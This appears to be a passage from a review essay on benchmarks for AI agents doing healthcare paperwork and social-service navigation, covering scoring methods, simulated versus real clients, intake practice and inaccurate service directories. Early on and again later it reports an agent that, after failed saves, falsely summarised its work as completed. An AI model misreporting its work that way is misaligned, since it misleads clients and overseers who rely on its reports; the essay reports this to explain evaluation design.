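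Chen and colleagues require each attempt to pass two checks. First, a program inspects what the agent saved in the simulator. In care management, it checks that the phases happened in order, that consent was recorded, that the plan has all its parts and that the agent changed nothing outside its own case. Second, a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, judges the quality of the work, including whether the assessment and plan are supported by the chart or the conversation. It judges each criterion three times, and the majority result is used.

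The program catches agents that claim to have finished when they haven't. In one care-management attempt, the simulator kept rejecting an agent's entries because of their date format. The agent stopped trying to save them and wrote a summary confidently stating that the assessment was completed, the plan finalised and the case closed, though the system had accepted none of this. A grader who read only the summary could easily have passed the attempt.

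### Two ways to count three attempts

Each agent attempts every task three times, because one success may be luck. Let n be the number of attempts at a task, c the number that pass, and C(a, b) the number of ways to choose b items from a. Chen and colleagues then calculate two scores:

pass@k = the average over all tasks of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = the average over all tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

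Pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k the chance that all k do. When an agent attempts each task three times, pass@1 is the average share of attempts that succeed, while pass^3 is the share of tasks on which all three succeed. A task that the agent passes twice therefore counts as two-thirds of a success towards pass@1 and nothing towards pass^3. For a client with a single case and no second chance, pass@1 is the likelihood of success on a case like those in the test. An organisation that wants to know which cases it can hand over without checking would look at pass^3.

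The best agent in the paper, Anthropic's Claude Code running the model Opus 4.6, had a pass@1 of 28.0% (63 successes in 225 attempts) and a pass^3 of 18.7% (14 of the 75 tasks passed on all three attempts). If it had had the same 28% chance of passing every task, it would have passed only about 2% of them three times in a row. Its successes were concentrated in a small group of tasks. The 14 tasks it always passed account for 42 of the 63 successes, and the other 21 successes can cover at most 21 tasks, so it failed at least 40 tasks on all three attempts. An organisation could give such an agent the cases it handles well, provided that someone could identify them beforehand.

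On 17 of the 75 tasks, every agent failed every attempt. Each of those tasks had 90 attempts across the 30 combinations of model and supporting software. These tasks may be very hard, or their scoring may contain mistakes. Even if all 17 are faulty and are excluded, the best agent passed only 36% of its attempts at the other 58.

A healthcare worker with no part in designing the tasks or their scoring tried 15 of them and completed 13, a rate far above 28.0%. One person is a weak basis for comparison, but the result shows that at least those 13 tasks are feasible.

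### Care management, alone and in a queue

Care management was the hardest of the three kinds of work for most agents. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 did best on a single attempt, passing 32.0% of these tasks, and no agent passed more than 8.0% (two of the 25 patients) on all three attempts. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 32.0% of tasks in utilisation review but 1.3% in care management. So an agent's success with insurance paperwork is a poor guide to how well it would handle a patient on the phone.

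The average pass rate over all 30 combinations was 6.5%. Agents did better with willing patients but still passed only 11.5% of attempts, and no agent passed all three attempts with any willing patient. The published percentages imply that agents passed all three attempts in only three of the 750 pairings of agent and patient. The healthcare worker completed four of the five care-management tasks they tried.

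Chen and colleagues also gave two agents all 25 cases of one kind in a single session, which is closer to a case manager's ordinary workload. The agents could take the cases in any order. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed on a single attempt.

| Kind of work | GPT-5.5, one case at a time | GPT-5.5, 25 queued | Opus 4.7, one case at a time | Opus 4.7, 25 queued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
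| Prior authorisation | 29.3% | 8.0% | 24.0% | 8.0% |
| Utilisation review | 32.0% | 2.7% | 17.3% | 1.3% |
| Care management | 1.3% | 0.0% | 32.0% | 2.7% |

The six queued results average 3.8%. The agents opened many cases, saved partial work and left most of them unfinished. In the sessions that Chen and colleagues inspected, a median of 21 cases were open at once, and the agent's working memory held conversations with different patients at the same time. Running out of memory can't fully explain the results, because Opus 4.7 used only about half of its memory capacity in care management and completed roughly as many cases as GPT-5.5.

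A developer could avoid much of this by starting a separate session for each client, as in the main test. But someone would still have to decide which client needs a call today, and neither version of the test scores that decision.

### How much depends on the judge

The language model that grades χ-Bench comes from the same company as several of the agents it grades, so Chen and colleagues had GLM-5.2, a model from another developer, regrade three agents. The leading agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, fell from 28.0% to 21.8%, while Codex with GPT-5.5 stayed at 20.9%. The gap between them shrank from seven percentage points to less than one. A third agent, which ran on a GLM model, fell from 18.7% to 16.4%, so GLM-5.2 did not simply give higher scores to its own model family.

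A human reviewer agreed with the original judge on 66 of 69 criteria, but the review covered only nine attempts. The benchmark is also small, so the GLM agent's score of 18.7%, for example, has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The ranking of the leading agents is therefore uncertain. The finding that they all fail most tasks is much more reliable, because it holds under both judges.

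### HealthAdminBench: when one missing document spoils the form

An agent can fill in most of an application correctly and still leave the client with nothing, because an office may reject an application that lacks one document. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a task as complete only if the agent passes every subtask. The agents work in imitations of a hospital records system, two insurers' websites and a fax system, where they click and type as an office worker would. The 135 tasks, which contain 1,698 subtasks in total, involve requesting authorisation, dealing with claims an insurer has refused, and ordering medical equipment for patients.

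In April 2026, OpenAI's computer-use agent with GPT-5.4 passed 82.8% of subtasks, the highest share of any agent. Anthropic's agent with Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most whole tasks, at 36.3%. The average task has between 12 and 13 subtasks. If an agent had an independent 82.8% chance of passing each subtask, it would complete about 9% of tasks of that length. GPT-5.4 completed 26.7%, according to Steel.dev's *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a leaderboard from June. Its errors must therefore have clustered in certain tasks, as they did in χ-Bench. Bedi and colleagues trace many of the failures to handling documents and moving information between systems.

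How a page is presented to an agent can matter more than which model the agent runs on. Steel.dev reports that Opus 4.6 completed 14.8% of tasks in the paper's standard set-up, working from screenshots, and 51.9% when it instead received a structured description of the buttons and fields. With instructions written for each task, some agents exceeded 90%. Bedi and colleagues found that training an open model on 100 tasks also raised its success on unseen tasks by 23 percentage points, putting it ahead of the best commercial agent.

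Low scores on this benchmark may therefore reflect unfamiliarity with a website more than a lack of ability, and developers can raise them quickly. But the improvement comes from help with four systems. A navigator deals with a different form at almost every charity and county office, and few of them will give an agent instructions or practice cases.

### Scores for newer models

Most of these figures are several months old, and newer models have come out since. The best result in the χ-Bench paper, 28.0%, already appears in WBOC's *Claude, GPT, Gemini Agents Fail 72% of U.S. Healthcare Workflows*, a launch announcement from May 2026. It is no longer the record. By June, Backlist's *Claude Code sets a CHI-Bench healthcare-agent record* credited Claude Code with a new high using Opus 4.8, though it gives no score.

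On 12 June 2026, Steel.dev listed HealthAdminBench scores of 51.9% for both Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic ran the tests itself, using its own version of the benchmark, a guide to each website, and Opus 4.8 as judge of the written work. It does not consider the results directly comparable with the published ones, so the rise from 36.3% can't all be attributed to better models.

The most recent scores come from a neighbouring field. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 75 clinical and research tasks, such as querying patient databases and interpreting pathology images. In the version of 27 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 57.3% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra 50.7%. These models might also do much better than their predecessors at navigation, but scores on tasks like these are little help in judging how they would question a client about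 her electricity bill.

### Where each test stops

Two better-known benchmarks have less to do with navigation but give context for the others. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline under a short policy document, and a program checks whether the company's final database matches the expected result. HealthBench tests a model on health conversations (5,000 of them, according to the healthcare vendor Commure), and graders mark its answers against criteria written by experts. The model has no tools and changes no records.

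The table sets all six against the chain of seven links: need, disclosure, match, contact, acceptance, help received and need resolved.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | What counts as success | Last link scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoosierHelp | Questions a client and searches a directory | It recommends the one stored service for each need | Match |
| Food4All | Does the same for food services only | It recommends any acceptable service | Match |
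| χ-Bench, care management | Reads a chart, phones a patient and writes a plan | The record is complete and the judge finds the work sound | Match, in the form of a plan |
| χ-Bench, prior authorisation | Assembles a request to an insurer | The case reaches the right status with the right documents | Contact |
| χ-Bench, utilisation review | Decides on a request for the insurer | The decision and its reasons fit the policy | Acceptance, from the insurer's side |
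| HealthAdminBench | Works through records, insurers' websites and a fax system | Every subtask passes | Contact |
| τ-bench | Serves shop and airline customers | The database matches the expected result | The database change is itself the service |
| HealthBench | Answers health questions | The answer meets the experts' criteria | Match at most, as advice |

The entry for χ-Bench's care management needs a qualification, because the patient does enrol in the care-management programme, so the test runs as far as acceptance for that one service. For the needs the programme is meant to address, such as therapy or transport, the test ends with a plan. The χ-Bench tasks also don't join up into a longer chain when agents work on both sides. In a separate test where one agent filed requests and another reviewed them, no case passed.

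Checking a database makes sense in τ-bench because once the airline's system shows the new booking, the customer has a seat on the new flight. But an entry in a case record doesn't guarantee that a client will get her ride.

### What an agent's score is evidence of

These benchmarks provide good evidence about particular kinds of failure. The agents dropped a client's second need, invented a county and reported work that the system had never saved, even though the tests were in some ways easier than real work. HealthAdminBench leaves out login codes and session timeouts, and HoosierHelp's directory contains only services with clear hours and document requirements. A real client would be exposed to the same failures and others. Developers can also use records of the agents' actions to find the step that went wrong, which is hard to do from a complaint weeks later.

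The failure rates are less likely to carry over to real clients. The tests are harder than real work because they use all-or-nothing scoring and accept only one correct answer, but easier because the records are tidy and the clients truthful. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. HoosierHelp's developers acknowledge that several services may suit a real person, and that their directory may not reflect which providers are open, whom they accept or whether they have room. They want any live service to include human oversight and current checks with providers. Chen and colleagues list the small number of tasks, the restriction to US managed care and the lack of a strong human baseline among their study's limits. There is somewhat better evidence that the HealthAdminBench tasks are realistic, since Bedi and colleagues spent more than 100 hours observing administrative staff and had two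 independent experts review 40 of the tasks.

Chen and colleagues describe a high score on their benchmark as necessary but not sufficient for live use. They are clearly right that it is not sufficient, but the claim that it is necessary is more doubtful, at least as a general rule for tests like these. An agent that offered the client with the electricity bill two suitable funds, in case the first had run out of money, would fail HoosierHelp's exact match, even though she would be better off than with the one correct answer.

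## Learning what a client needs, and how simulated clients differ from real ones

HoosierHelp and Food4All give each simulated client a need and a set of facts, which the client usually supplies when the agent asks. A real client may name one problem and hold back another, or leave out the fact that determines which service can help her. Navigators need skill to learn these things, but a test with a simulated client may require little of it. When researchers compared simulated users with people on the same tasks, agents mostly did better with the simulated users, though in some cases the simulator made an agent look worse than it was.

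### Why clients leave things out

For *Potential for Bias in Social Needs Data Collection and Screening Activities*, Vest, Harle and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 patients and 20 health professionals in Indiana and Florida. Some of the reasons they heard for not mentioning a need could easily apply to the client with the lung scan. A Florida patient said that people who can't afford the journey will ring to reschedule an appointment without saying why, because it is embarrassing. The clinic then records a changed appointment but not a transport problem. An Indiana patient was reluctant to mention utilities or transport to a doctor because it wasn't clear what the doctor could do about them.

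Other clients are afraid of what will happen if they speak. A physician told Vest and colleagues about elderly patients who hid unlivable conditions at home because they wanted to stay there. *A coalition-driven examination of organization capacity to address food insecurity* reports that undocumented patients in Houston often hesitated to say they were short of food, out of mistrust or fear of reprisal. *Implementing active surveillance for tuberculosis*, a South African study, quotes a man who couldn't talk to a visiting health worker because his family was in the room and didn't know he had HIV.

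A client may also not know which fact matters. *Addressing the quality of paediatric primary care* describes a South African programme whose guide prompted nurses to ask about social problems. One nurse learned that a mother had no identity document, so she hadn't registered her child and couldn't apply for a grant. A mother in this position might ask for food or money without mentioning the missing document.

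Most patients accept questions about social needs in principle. *Screening Health-Related Social Needs in Hospitals*, a systematic review, cites a study in which 85% of patients agreed their health system should ask these questions. But patients who approve of the questions may still not answer them. In *Integrating social determinants of health screening and referral*, ten patients advising on emergency department screening first said the questions would be no problem for them. Embarrassment and vulnerability came up only when they discussed how the screening would work.

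### How experienced workers find out

Most of the evidence on good intake comes from workers describing their own methods, though in a few studies researchers watched or listened. The accounts agree fairly well on the order of events.

A worker usually starts with a referral note, which can mislead. A community health worker told Vest and colleagues that referrals sometimes don't describe the real problem. *What are the challenges that social prescribers face* is about link workers who connect people with dementia to local support. These workers check the reason for the referral with the client and let her lead the conversation, because the note may reflect only the doctor's view and her needs may have changed since the referral.

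Workers then introduce themselves to the client. One worker in *Community health worker perspectives* lets clients ask questions first, and another uses open questions to find the root cause of a problem. In interviews for *Implementation of social needs screening for minoritized patients* (Lemon, LeClair and colleagues, 2024), navigators at five Boston cancer centres said they strongly preferred to have these conversations in person. By telephone, some patients didn't understand who was calling or why, and answered no to every question.

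The worker then asks about areas where people commonly need help. The Boston navigators had a list of nine, including transport and utilities, but they disliked reading from a checklist and had asked for training in how to raise sensitive subjects. One of them would ask where a patient lived, whether she felt safe there and whether the house had lead paint, and would mention having had lead paint too. In the South African clinics, by contrast, researchers watched health workers phrase routine questions in a way that ruled problems out, and sometimes play down the problems caregivers mentioned. Long lists also tired clients in the tuberculosis study and made their answers less reliable. A list is still useful as a reminder, since the nurse learned of the missing identity document because of a prompt.

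How a worker responds to an answer can affect what the client reveals next. *The Patients' Practises Disclosing Subjective Experiences in the Psychiatric Intake Interview* analysed ten interviews in which patients revealed a troubling experience in response to a medical question. In one smooth pattern, the patient answered the question, the clinician acknowledged the answer, and the patient then described what was troubling her. An AI agent that moves to its next question as soon as it has a usable answer might miss that disclosure.

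Finally, good workers leave room for another conversation. The nurses in *‘The weight of the world on your shoulders’*, who assess newly arrived asylum seekers, don't press for disclosure and invite people to come back. The Boston protocol repeats its questions after three months. In New Hampshire, two nurses guided colonoscopy patients entirely by telephone. They asked about transport and fear at the start, tried to resolve any problems while explaining the bowel preparation, and returned to them when reviewing it. *Assessing the implementation of a patient navigation intervention for colonoscopy screening* (DeGroff, Gressard and colleagues, 2019) reports that navigation took an average of 124 minutes per patient, including preparation and record-keeping, and that 97.3% of 443 patients completed the colonoscopy. The programme paid for the procedure, and its staff thought their patients unusually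 motivated, so the high completion rate can't be credited to the intake conversations alone. The result does show that a worker doesn't have to meet every client in person.

Lemon and colleagues found that trained navigators interviewed 69% of 588 women about their social needs within 90 days, with rates from 40% to 100% across the five centres. The patients who later described the interview as comfortable all spoke English and had completed it, so the evidence may leave out the women who were least at ease.

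Language models seem worse than experienced clinicians at learning what a client needs, though they are better at sounding kind. *MentalHospital* (2026) had 12 models and 8 human experts conduct interviews in a virtual psychiatric setting. The experts scored 4.25 for professional interviewing, which includes gathering information efficiently, and the best models scored 3.72. For expressed empathy, the experts scored 1.22 and the best models 2.16. Warm phrases may encourage a client to keep talking, but an agent still has to ask practical questions, such as how she will get to the hospital.

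### What simulated users do differently

The closest comparisons of simulated users and people use τ-bench, the test with shop and airline customers. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, with three people per task, then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators, and most of the general-purpose simulators gave it a higher score than people did.

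The table compares people with one of the simulators, GPT-4o, by the share of the customer's messages that had each feature.

| Feature of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switches to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to give too many details at once. Where a person might write that she needs help with a return, a simulator would add a full name, an email address, an order number and a date. The agent then doesn't have to work out what is missing and ask for it. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while simulators politely tried another way. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators put the agent in an "easy mode".

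A simulated client who gives away information early can spoil a test of intake without changing the score. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, checked whether simulated users followed their instructions, including one to withhold facts until the agent asked for them. They ran seven simulators on 375 customer-service tasks with GPT-5.5 as the agent. In 24.4% of the conversations that counted as successes, the simulated user had broken at least one instruction, most often by revealing information too soon. One simulated user, for example, opened a call by giving a name and phone number.

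Agents passed about as often with over-talkative users as with other users. The pass rates differed by an average of four percentage points, and the direction of the difference varied. But in successful conversations with an over-talkative user, the agent made about one fewer tool call and asked fewer questions, so it got full credit even though the user had done part of its work. The effect on the score could be larger in a test such as HoosierHelp, where the agent needs to know all the client's limits to get the search exactly right.

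Jain and Sandhu measured how well simulated clients followed instructions, not how closely they resembled real people, and a real caller may well begin with her name and number. The same language model also wrote the criteria and judged the conversations. Still, the benchmark's developers told simulated clients to wait to be asked for such details because they wanted to see whether the agent would ask. A simulator that volunteers them removes that part of the test.

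Changing only the simulator can move an agent's score by more than the gap between competing agents. In Jain and Sandhu's tests, the same agent scored between 64.4% and 79.6%, depending on the simulator. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o scored 67.0% on τ-bench's shop tasks with one simulated customer and 75.9% with another. By comparison, the two leading agents on χ-Bench were seven points apart under the original judge. Using a more capable model as the client may not solve the problem, because Zhou and colleagues found that, outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models did not reliably behave more like human users.

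### Whom the simulator resembles

Seshadri and colleagues also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, to carry out a selection of 18 shop tasks. They sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty, according to how often the agent had succeeded with a simulated user. If sᵢ is the success rate with simulated users at level i, hᵢ the rate with people, and wᵢ the share of the human conversations at that level, then

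calibration error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

This is the average distance between the simulated and the human result, and a perfect simulator would score zero. The table gives the figures for participants aged 18 to 34.

| Participants | Calibration error, in points | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
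| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The simulator was least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and for Indian participants. Across all ages in the United States, the error was 20.3 points for AAVE speakers and 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. All the AAVE speakers were Black and all the Standard American English speakers were white, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. Whatever the cause, a navigation service's simulated score may be roughly right for some clients and badly wrong for others.

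### When simulation underrates an agent

Testing with simulated users can understate an agent's success rate as well as overstate it. On tasks where the agent had failed all five times with a simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Seshadri and colleagues chose equal numbers of tasks at each of the six levels, from zero to five successes, so the overall simulated success rate was 50%. The overall rate with people was 45.2%. The averages are close only because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. At a typical level, the simulated rate was about 15 points off.

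Some of the underrating comes from how the tasks were sorted. An agent with a 20% chance of success on a task will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time (0.8^5). On average, it would do better on new runs of that task even with the same simulator. With only five runs per task and three tasks per level, chance could account for a good part of the 30.8%.

Simulated users can also make an agent look worse than it is, because their mistakes count against it. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real ones, and attributed 40.0% of the simulated failures to the user alone. Jain and Sandhu found that the agent's pass rate was about 52 percentage points lower when a simulated user abandoned its goal or settled for something its instructions ruled out. Agents also succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate users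 or sound human than they did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions.

The scoring program can also be too strict. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the human participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program had failed. They also judged 33% of the program's successes to be failures or only partial successes. Given the program's 63.6% pass rate, these figures imply that the participants and the program disagreed about nearly half of all conversations, even though the participants' overall success rate would have been similar, at about 68%. The participants weren't necessarily right. A customer may be satisfied even though the agent changed the wrong order, and a client may believe she has applied to a fund that never received her form.

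Changing the simulator's instructions can help, but the effects are unpredictable. Seshadri and colleagues reduced the error for some of the worst-served groups by telling the simulator to be less polite. When Zhou and colleagues gave another simulator a more human persona, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index.

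Both studies probably understate how hard it is to simulate a navigation client, because their human participants were also playing a part. They had the facts in front of them and did not risk losing housing or anything else by disclosing them.

### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested people on deciding what kind of medical help to seek, a task much closer to navigation. The Oxford-led team asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine being the patient in everyday medical situations, drawn from a set of ten. Each participant had to choose a course of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might be responsible. The team randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly a search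 engine or a trusted website.

They also gave the full descriptions directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone, with the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| A simulated patient using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| A person using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

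The models nearly always recognised the problem from a full description, but people who used them chose the right course of action about as often as people who didn't, and were worse at naming a relevant condition.

The loss happened in two places, and the first was intake. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 95% of cases when they had the full description. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the first message left out necessary information. The participant added symptoms later in seven of those. Doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter, and the models didn't question participants enough. The second loss came when participants read the models' suggestions, because they often failed to pick out the correct one.

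Simulated patients' results barely predicted those of real people. Bean and colleagues compared the two scenario by scenario using a regression, where a coefficient of 1 would mean that if simulated patients scored ten points higher on a scenario, people also scored ten points higher. For choosing a course of action, the coefficients were between 0.20 and 0.33, depending on the model. For naming conditions, they were all slightly below zero, effectively no relationship. The simulated patients were also far too uniform. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

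The models in this trial date from 2024, and today's are much better, so the exact percentages are out of date. The participants also weren't ill, and a person with a real headache may describe it more fully than someone working from a page of text, or less fully if frightened. Even so, a newer model's score on the full description would predict people's results with it no better, unless the model has also become better at asking for what they leave out.

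### When the client mentions only the bill

Suppose the client with the lung scan contacts an AI agent about her electricity. The agent asks where she lives, what she earns and which papers she has, finds the right fund, and then asks whether she needs anything else. The table shows how a cooperative simulator and a frightened person might respond. The details are invented, but each reason for silence in the third column resembles one reported in the studies of intake.

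| Fact in her situation | A cooperative simulated client | A frightened person |
|---|---|---|
| She is two months behind on the bill | Says so in her first message, with the exact amount | Says she has "a question about a bill" |
| She has no car | Says so when the agent asks if she needs anything else | Says no, because she can't see what an electricity fund has to do with cars |
| She has a second scan at a hospital forty miles away | Gives the date and the place along with the request for a ride | Keeps her health to herself, since she has come about money |
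| She has already postponed the scan once | Mentions it if it is in her profile | Has told the hospital only that the day didn't suit her |

One general question is enough to uncover the simulated client's second need, but with the real client the agent records only one need, meets it and closes the case. If the profile contained only the bill, the agent would get full marks for this conversation.

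A navigator might settle the bill first, to give the client a reason to trust her, and then ask what else was coming up this month. The client might mention a hospital appointment she had rescheduled. The navigator could then ask how the client had planned to get there, which is easier to answer than whether she has a transport problem. An AI agent could ask the same questions, but we don't know whether this client would tell a machine more or less than she would tell a person.

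Developers could make the test harder by having the simulated client mention the scan only if the agent asks about her plans. They would then have to decide which questions lead the client to reveal which facts. If they simply invented these rules, the test could reward agents for guessing what the developers had in mind. It would be better to base the rules on recordings of real intake conversations, used with the clients' permission.

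### Measures for this step

The most direct check on an agent's intake is a second interview. A skilled navigator talks to the same client within a few days, without seeing the agent's notes, and evaluators compare the two lists of needs. Suppose that across a group of clients the agent finds 120 needs, the navigator finds 150, and 100 appear on both lists. The navigator confirmed 83% of the agent's findings (100 of 120), and the agent found 67% of the needs the navigator did (100 of 150). Guessing at needs would lower the first figure, while stopping at the first problem a client mentions, such as an electricity bill, would lower the second.

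We can also use the two lists to estimate roughly how many needs both interviews missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. The same calculation gives 120 × 150 / 100 = 180 needs, ten more than the 170 on the two lists together. It assumes that the agent and the navigator find needs independently. But a client who hides something from one will often hide it from the other, so the true total is probably higher.

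The second interview has an advantage because the client has had time to think about the first. Evaluators can allow for this by randomly choosing half the clients to speak to the navigator first. They should report results separately by language and age. They should also count the clients who gave up before the end, since an agent could raise its share of needs found by asking so many questions that only the most patient clients remain.

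They should also record whether the client wants help with each need. In one study in the hospital review, 25% of patients with a social need declined services or said they no longer needed them. An agent that finds such needs has done this step correctly, even if the right next action is to do nothing.

Simulated clients need to be checked against real ones before anyone relies on the scores they produce. Zhou and colleagues suggest having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents' ranking stays the same. For intake, researchers could also compare how many needs real and simulated clients reveal in their first message, after a general question, and after a specific one. If nearly every simulated client mentions that she has no car when asked "anything else?" but only a third of real clients do, the simulator isn't yet a fair test of how well an agent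 asks questions.

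## Knowing which local services can help today

Once a worker knows a client needs a ride to the hospital and help with an electricity bill, she has to find services that will take this client now. A directory gives each service's address, hours and eligibility rules. An experienced navigator may also know which fund has run out of money and which office requires a document that its listing doesn't mention. HoosierHelp and Food4All test how well an agent searches a directory, but not whether the listings are still accurate.

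### What a listing leaves out

The table imagines a listing for the client's electricity fund next to what a navigator in the same county might know about it.

| Question | Directory listing | Experienced navigator |
|---|---|---|
| Does the fund have money? | "Helps with overdue bills" | It usually runs out by the tenth of the month |
| How does a client get through? | A phone number and office hours | Mornings go to voicemail, and the person who decides is in after two |
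| Which papers does she need? | Photo ID and a recent bill | The office sends people home if they don't bring the disconnection notice |
| How will the staff treat her? | Nothing | One receptionist is short with anyone who asks for an interpreter |

Navigators pick up this knowledge on the job. Phillips and colleagues followed a DuPage County navigator for three days. She had been in the post for five years and had previously worked for the county health department. She shared a room with another navigator, and she talked with colleagues about particular patients and current immigration policy. She also called a cancer centre for paperwork about a patient who needed a cervical smear every year because she took the drug tamoxifen. The state screening programme pays for yearly smears in such cases only if someone justifies them, and a general listing would probably omit that rule.

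Much of the work is checking by phone. In *The Feasibility of a Primary Care Based Navigation Service*, a navigator spent an average of 22 minutes per patient communicating with community services, not counting time spent researching them. DeGroff and colleagues observed that the New Hampshire colonoscopy navigators called clinic staff to confirm appointment details. Such calls are made for one patient but also keep the navigator's knowledge current for the next.

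That knowledge has weaknesses too. A navigator knows best the places she has dealt with, she may avoid an office because of one bad experience two years ago, and she takes what she knows with her when she changes jobs. Lemontree, a non-profit food helpline in the United States, collects similar knowledge from its clients instead. It uses their feedback to track food pantries' hours, stock and availability, according to Dalrymple's *Interview with Claire Bleiler, Chief of Staff at Lemontree*. According to Fast Forward, Lemontree has also built an AI model that weighs a pantry's ID requirements and other visitors' experiences. The model may rank a pantry ten minutes away above one around the corner that opens once a month.

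### The records HoosierHelp left out

Li and colleagues started with 9,987 records from Indiana's 211 directory and kept 3,971, about 40%. They don't claim the removed records are unimportant in real referrals. The counts below are theirs, but the last column is mostly inferred from their filtering rules.

| To stay in, a record needed | Removed | Left | Services and clients the cut may affect |
|---|---|---|---|
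| A local service area within Indiana | 1,200 | 8,787 | Statewide services, and clients in counties with few local ones |
| A schedule that a program could read | 1,364 | 7,423 | Services with irregular hours, perhaps including small volunteer-run charities |
| Readable document rules, or a blank field | 2,560 | 4,863 | Services that decide case by case, and clients without standard papers |
| Readable instructions for applying | 202 | 4,661 | Services with unusual or complicated ways in |
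| Other data for the benchmark, such as a usable category | 690 | 3,971 | Services linked to prisons or the military, and those offering many kinds of help |

The document rules caused the largest cut, removing more than a third of the records that had reached that step, including those with an ambiguous entry such as "call for details." A navigator who saw that entry would call the service. Some services may use it because the documents they require depend on the client, and a client who has lost her ID may need that flexibility.

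The remaining records look more certain than they are. If the documents field is blank, the search treats the service as requiring no documents, though the office may not have filled it in. Eligibility has 11 tags, such as "veteran" and "low income", and a service whose rules match none of them is treated as having no restrictions. A fund that helps any household, but only once a year, would therefore appear open to a client it had already helped that year.

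Every agent searches the same frozen copy of the directory, so the electricity fund never runs out of money and its phone number never changes. Agents also can't call the fund, so the benchmark can't distinguish an agent that would check first from one that would send the client straight there. Developers could test this by making some listings false and giving the agent a simulated phone line. To make the test realistic, they would need data on how often listings are wrong and in what ways.

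### How often listings are wrong

Most of that data comes from health insurers' directories. Investigators call the listed providers, usually posing as patients, and try to book an appointment. Petrie-Flom Center (2023) uses the common term "ghost network" for a directory that lists unavailable providers, such as those who have retired or no longer take the insurance.

HealthLeaders reports that US Senate Finance Committee staff called mental health providers on behalf of a made-up older relative with depression. New York's attorney general ran a similar check, according to *Insurers’ mental health provider directories inaccurate, New York attorney general says* in Becker's Behavioral Health. Arizona's insurance regulators called providers listed as taking new patients, according to ProPublica. In *A qualitative mystery shopper study* (Melgoza, Ismail and colleagues, 2025), callers with Medicaid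 plans tried to book a first appointment with a primary care office in or around Los Angeles, Houston or New York.

| Callers | Listings called | Calls that led to an appointment or an offer of one |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee staff | 120 | 18% |
| New York attorney general's office | 396 | 14% |
| Arizona regulators | 580 | 63% |
| Medicaid patients, calling in English | 66 | 47% |
| Medicaid patients, calling in Spanish | 63 | 29% |

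Results vary widely by place. In the Senate study alone, the success rate ranged from 0% in Oregon to 50% in Colorado. The failures also have different causes. A third of the Senate calls ended with inaccurate details, a dead number or an unreturned message, and a more careful directory would prevent many of these. Other providers had no room, which a directory can show only if someone has checked with the provider recently.

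The federal health department's inspector general checked whether listed mental health professionals had treated any of a plan's members. In private Medicare plans, 55% of those listed had treated none, compared with 28% in private Medicaid plans, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Private Medicare, Medicaid programs used mental health 'ghost networks'*. One had retired years earlier but was still listed at 19 locations. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Many Medicare Advantage and Medicaid Managed Care Plans* concludes that plans should not have listed most of these providers. Its recommendations for more accurate directories remain open, with updates due in 2027. Since July 2025, Medicaid directories have had to show whether a provider is taking new patients, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Mental Health Crisis*, but someone still has to keep that information up to date.

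The calls that Melgoza and colleagues transcribed show that getting an appointment can be hard even when the listed phone number is correct. Some offices listed by a Medicaid plan said they didn't take Medicaid. Others wouldn't book an appointment until the caller had phoned the insurer to get the name of the office's doctor put on their insurance card. Several receptionists hung up when a caller asked for someone who spoke Spanish. The researchers stopped listening to calls once they heard nothing new, so the percentages in the table are rough. A navigator who had called these offices before would know which ones to avoid.

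An agent that searches the open web may do no better. In *Rural Ambulatory Access for Semi-Urgent Care*, researchers used Google's map tools to find 415 clinics but could contact only 190, because the phone numbers for the rest were wrong or disconnected. That study is about a decade old, and online listings may have improved since.

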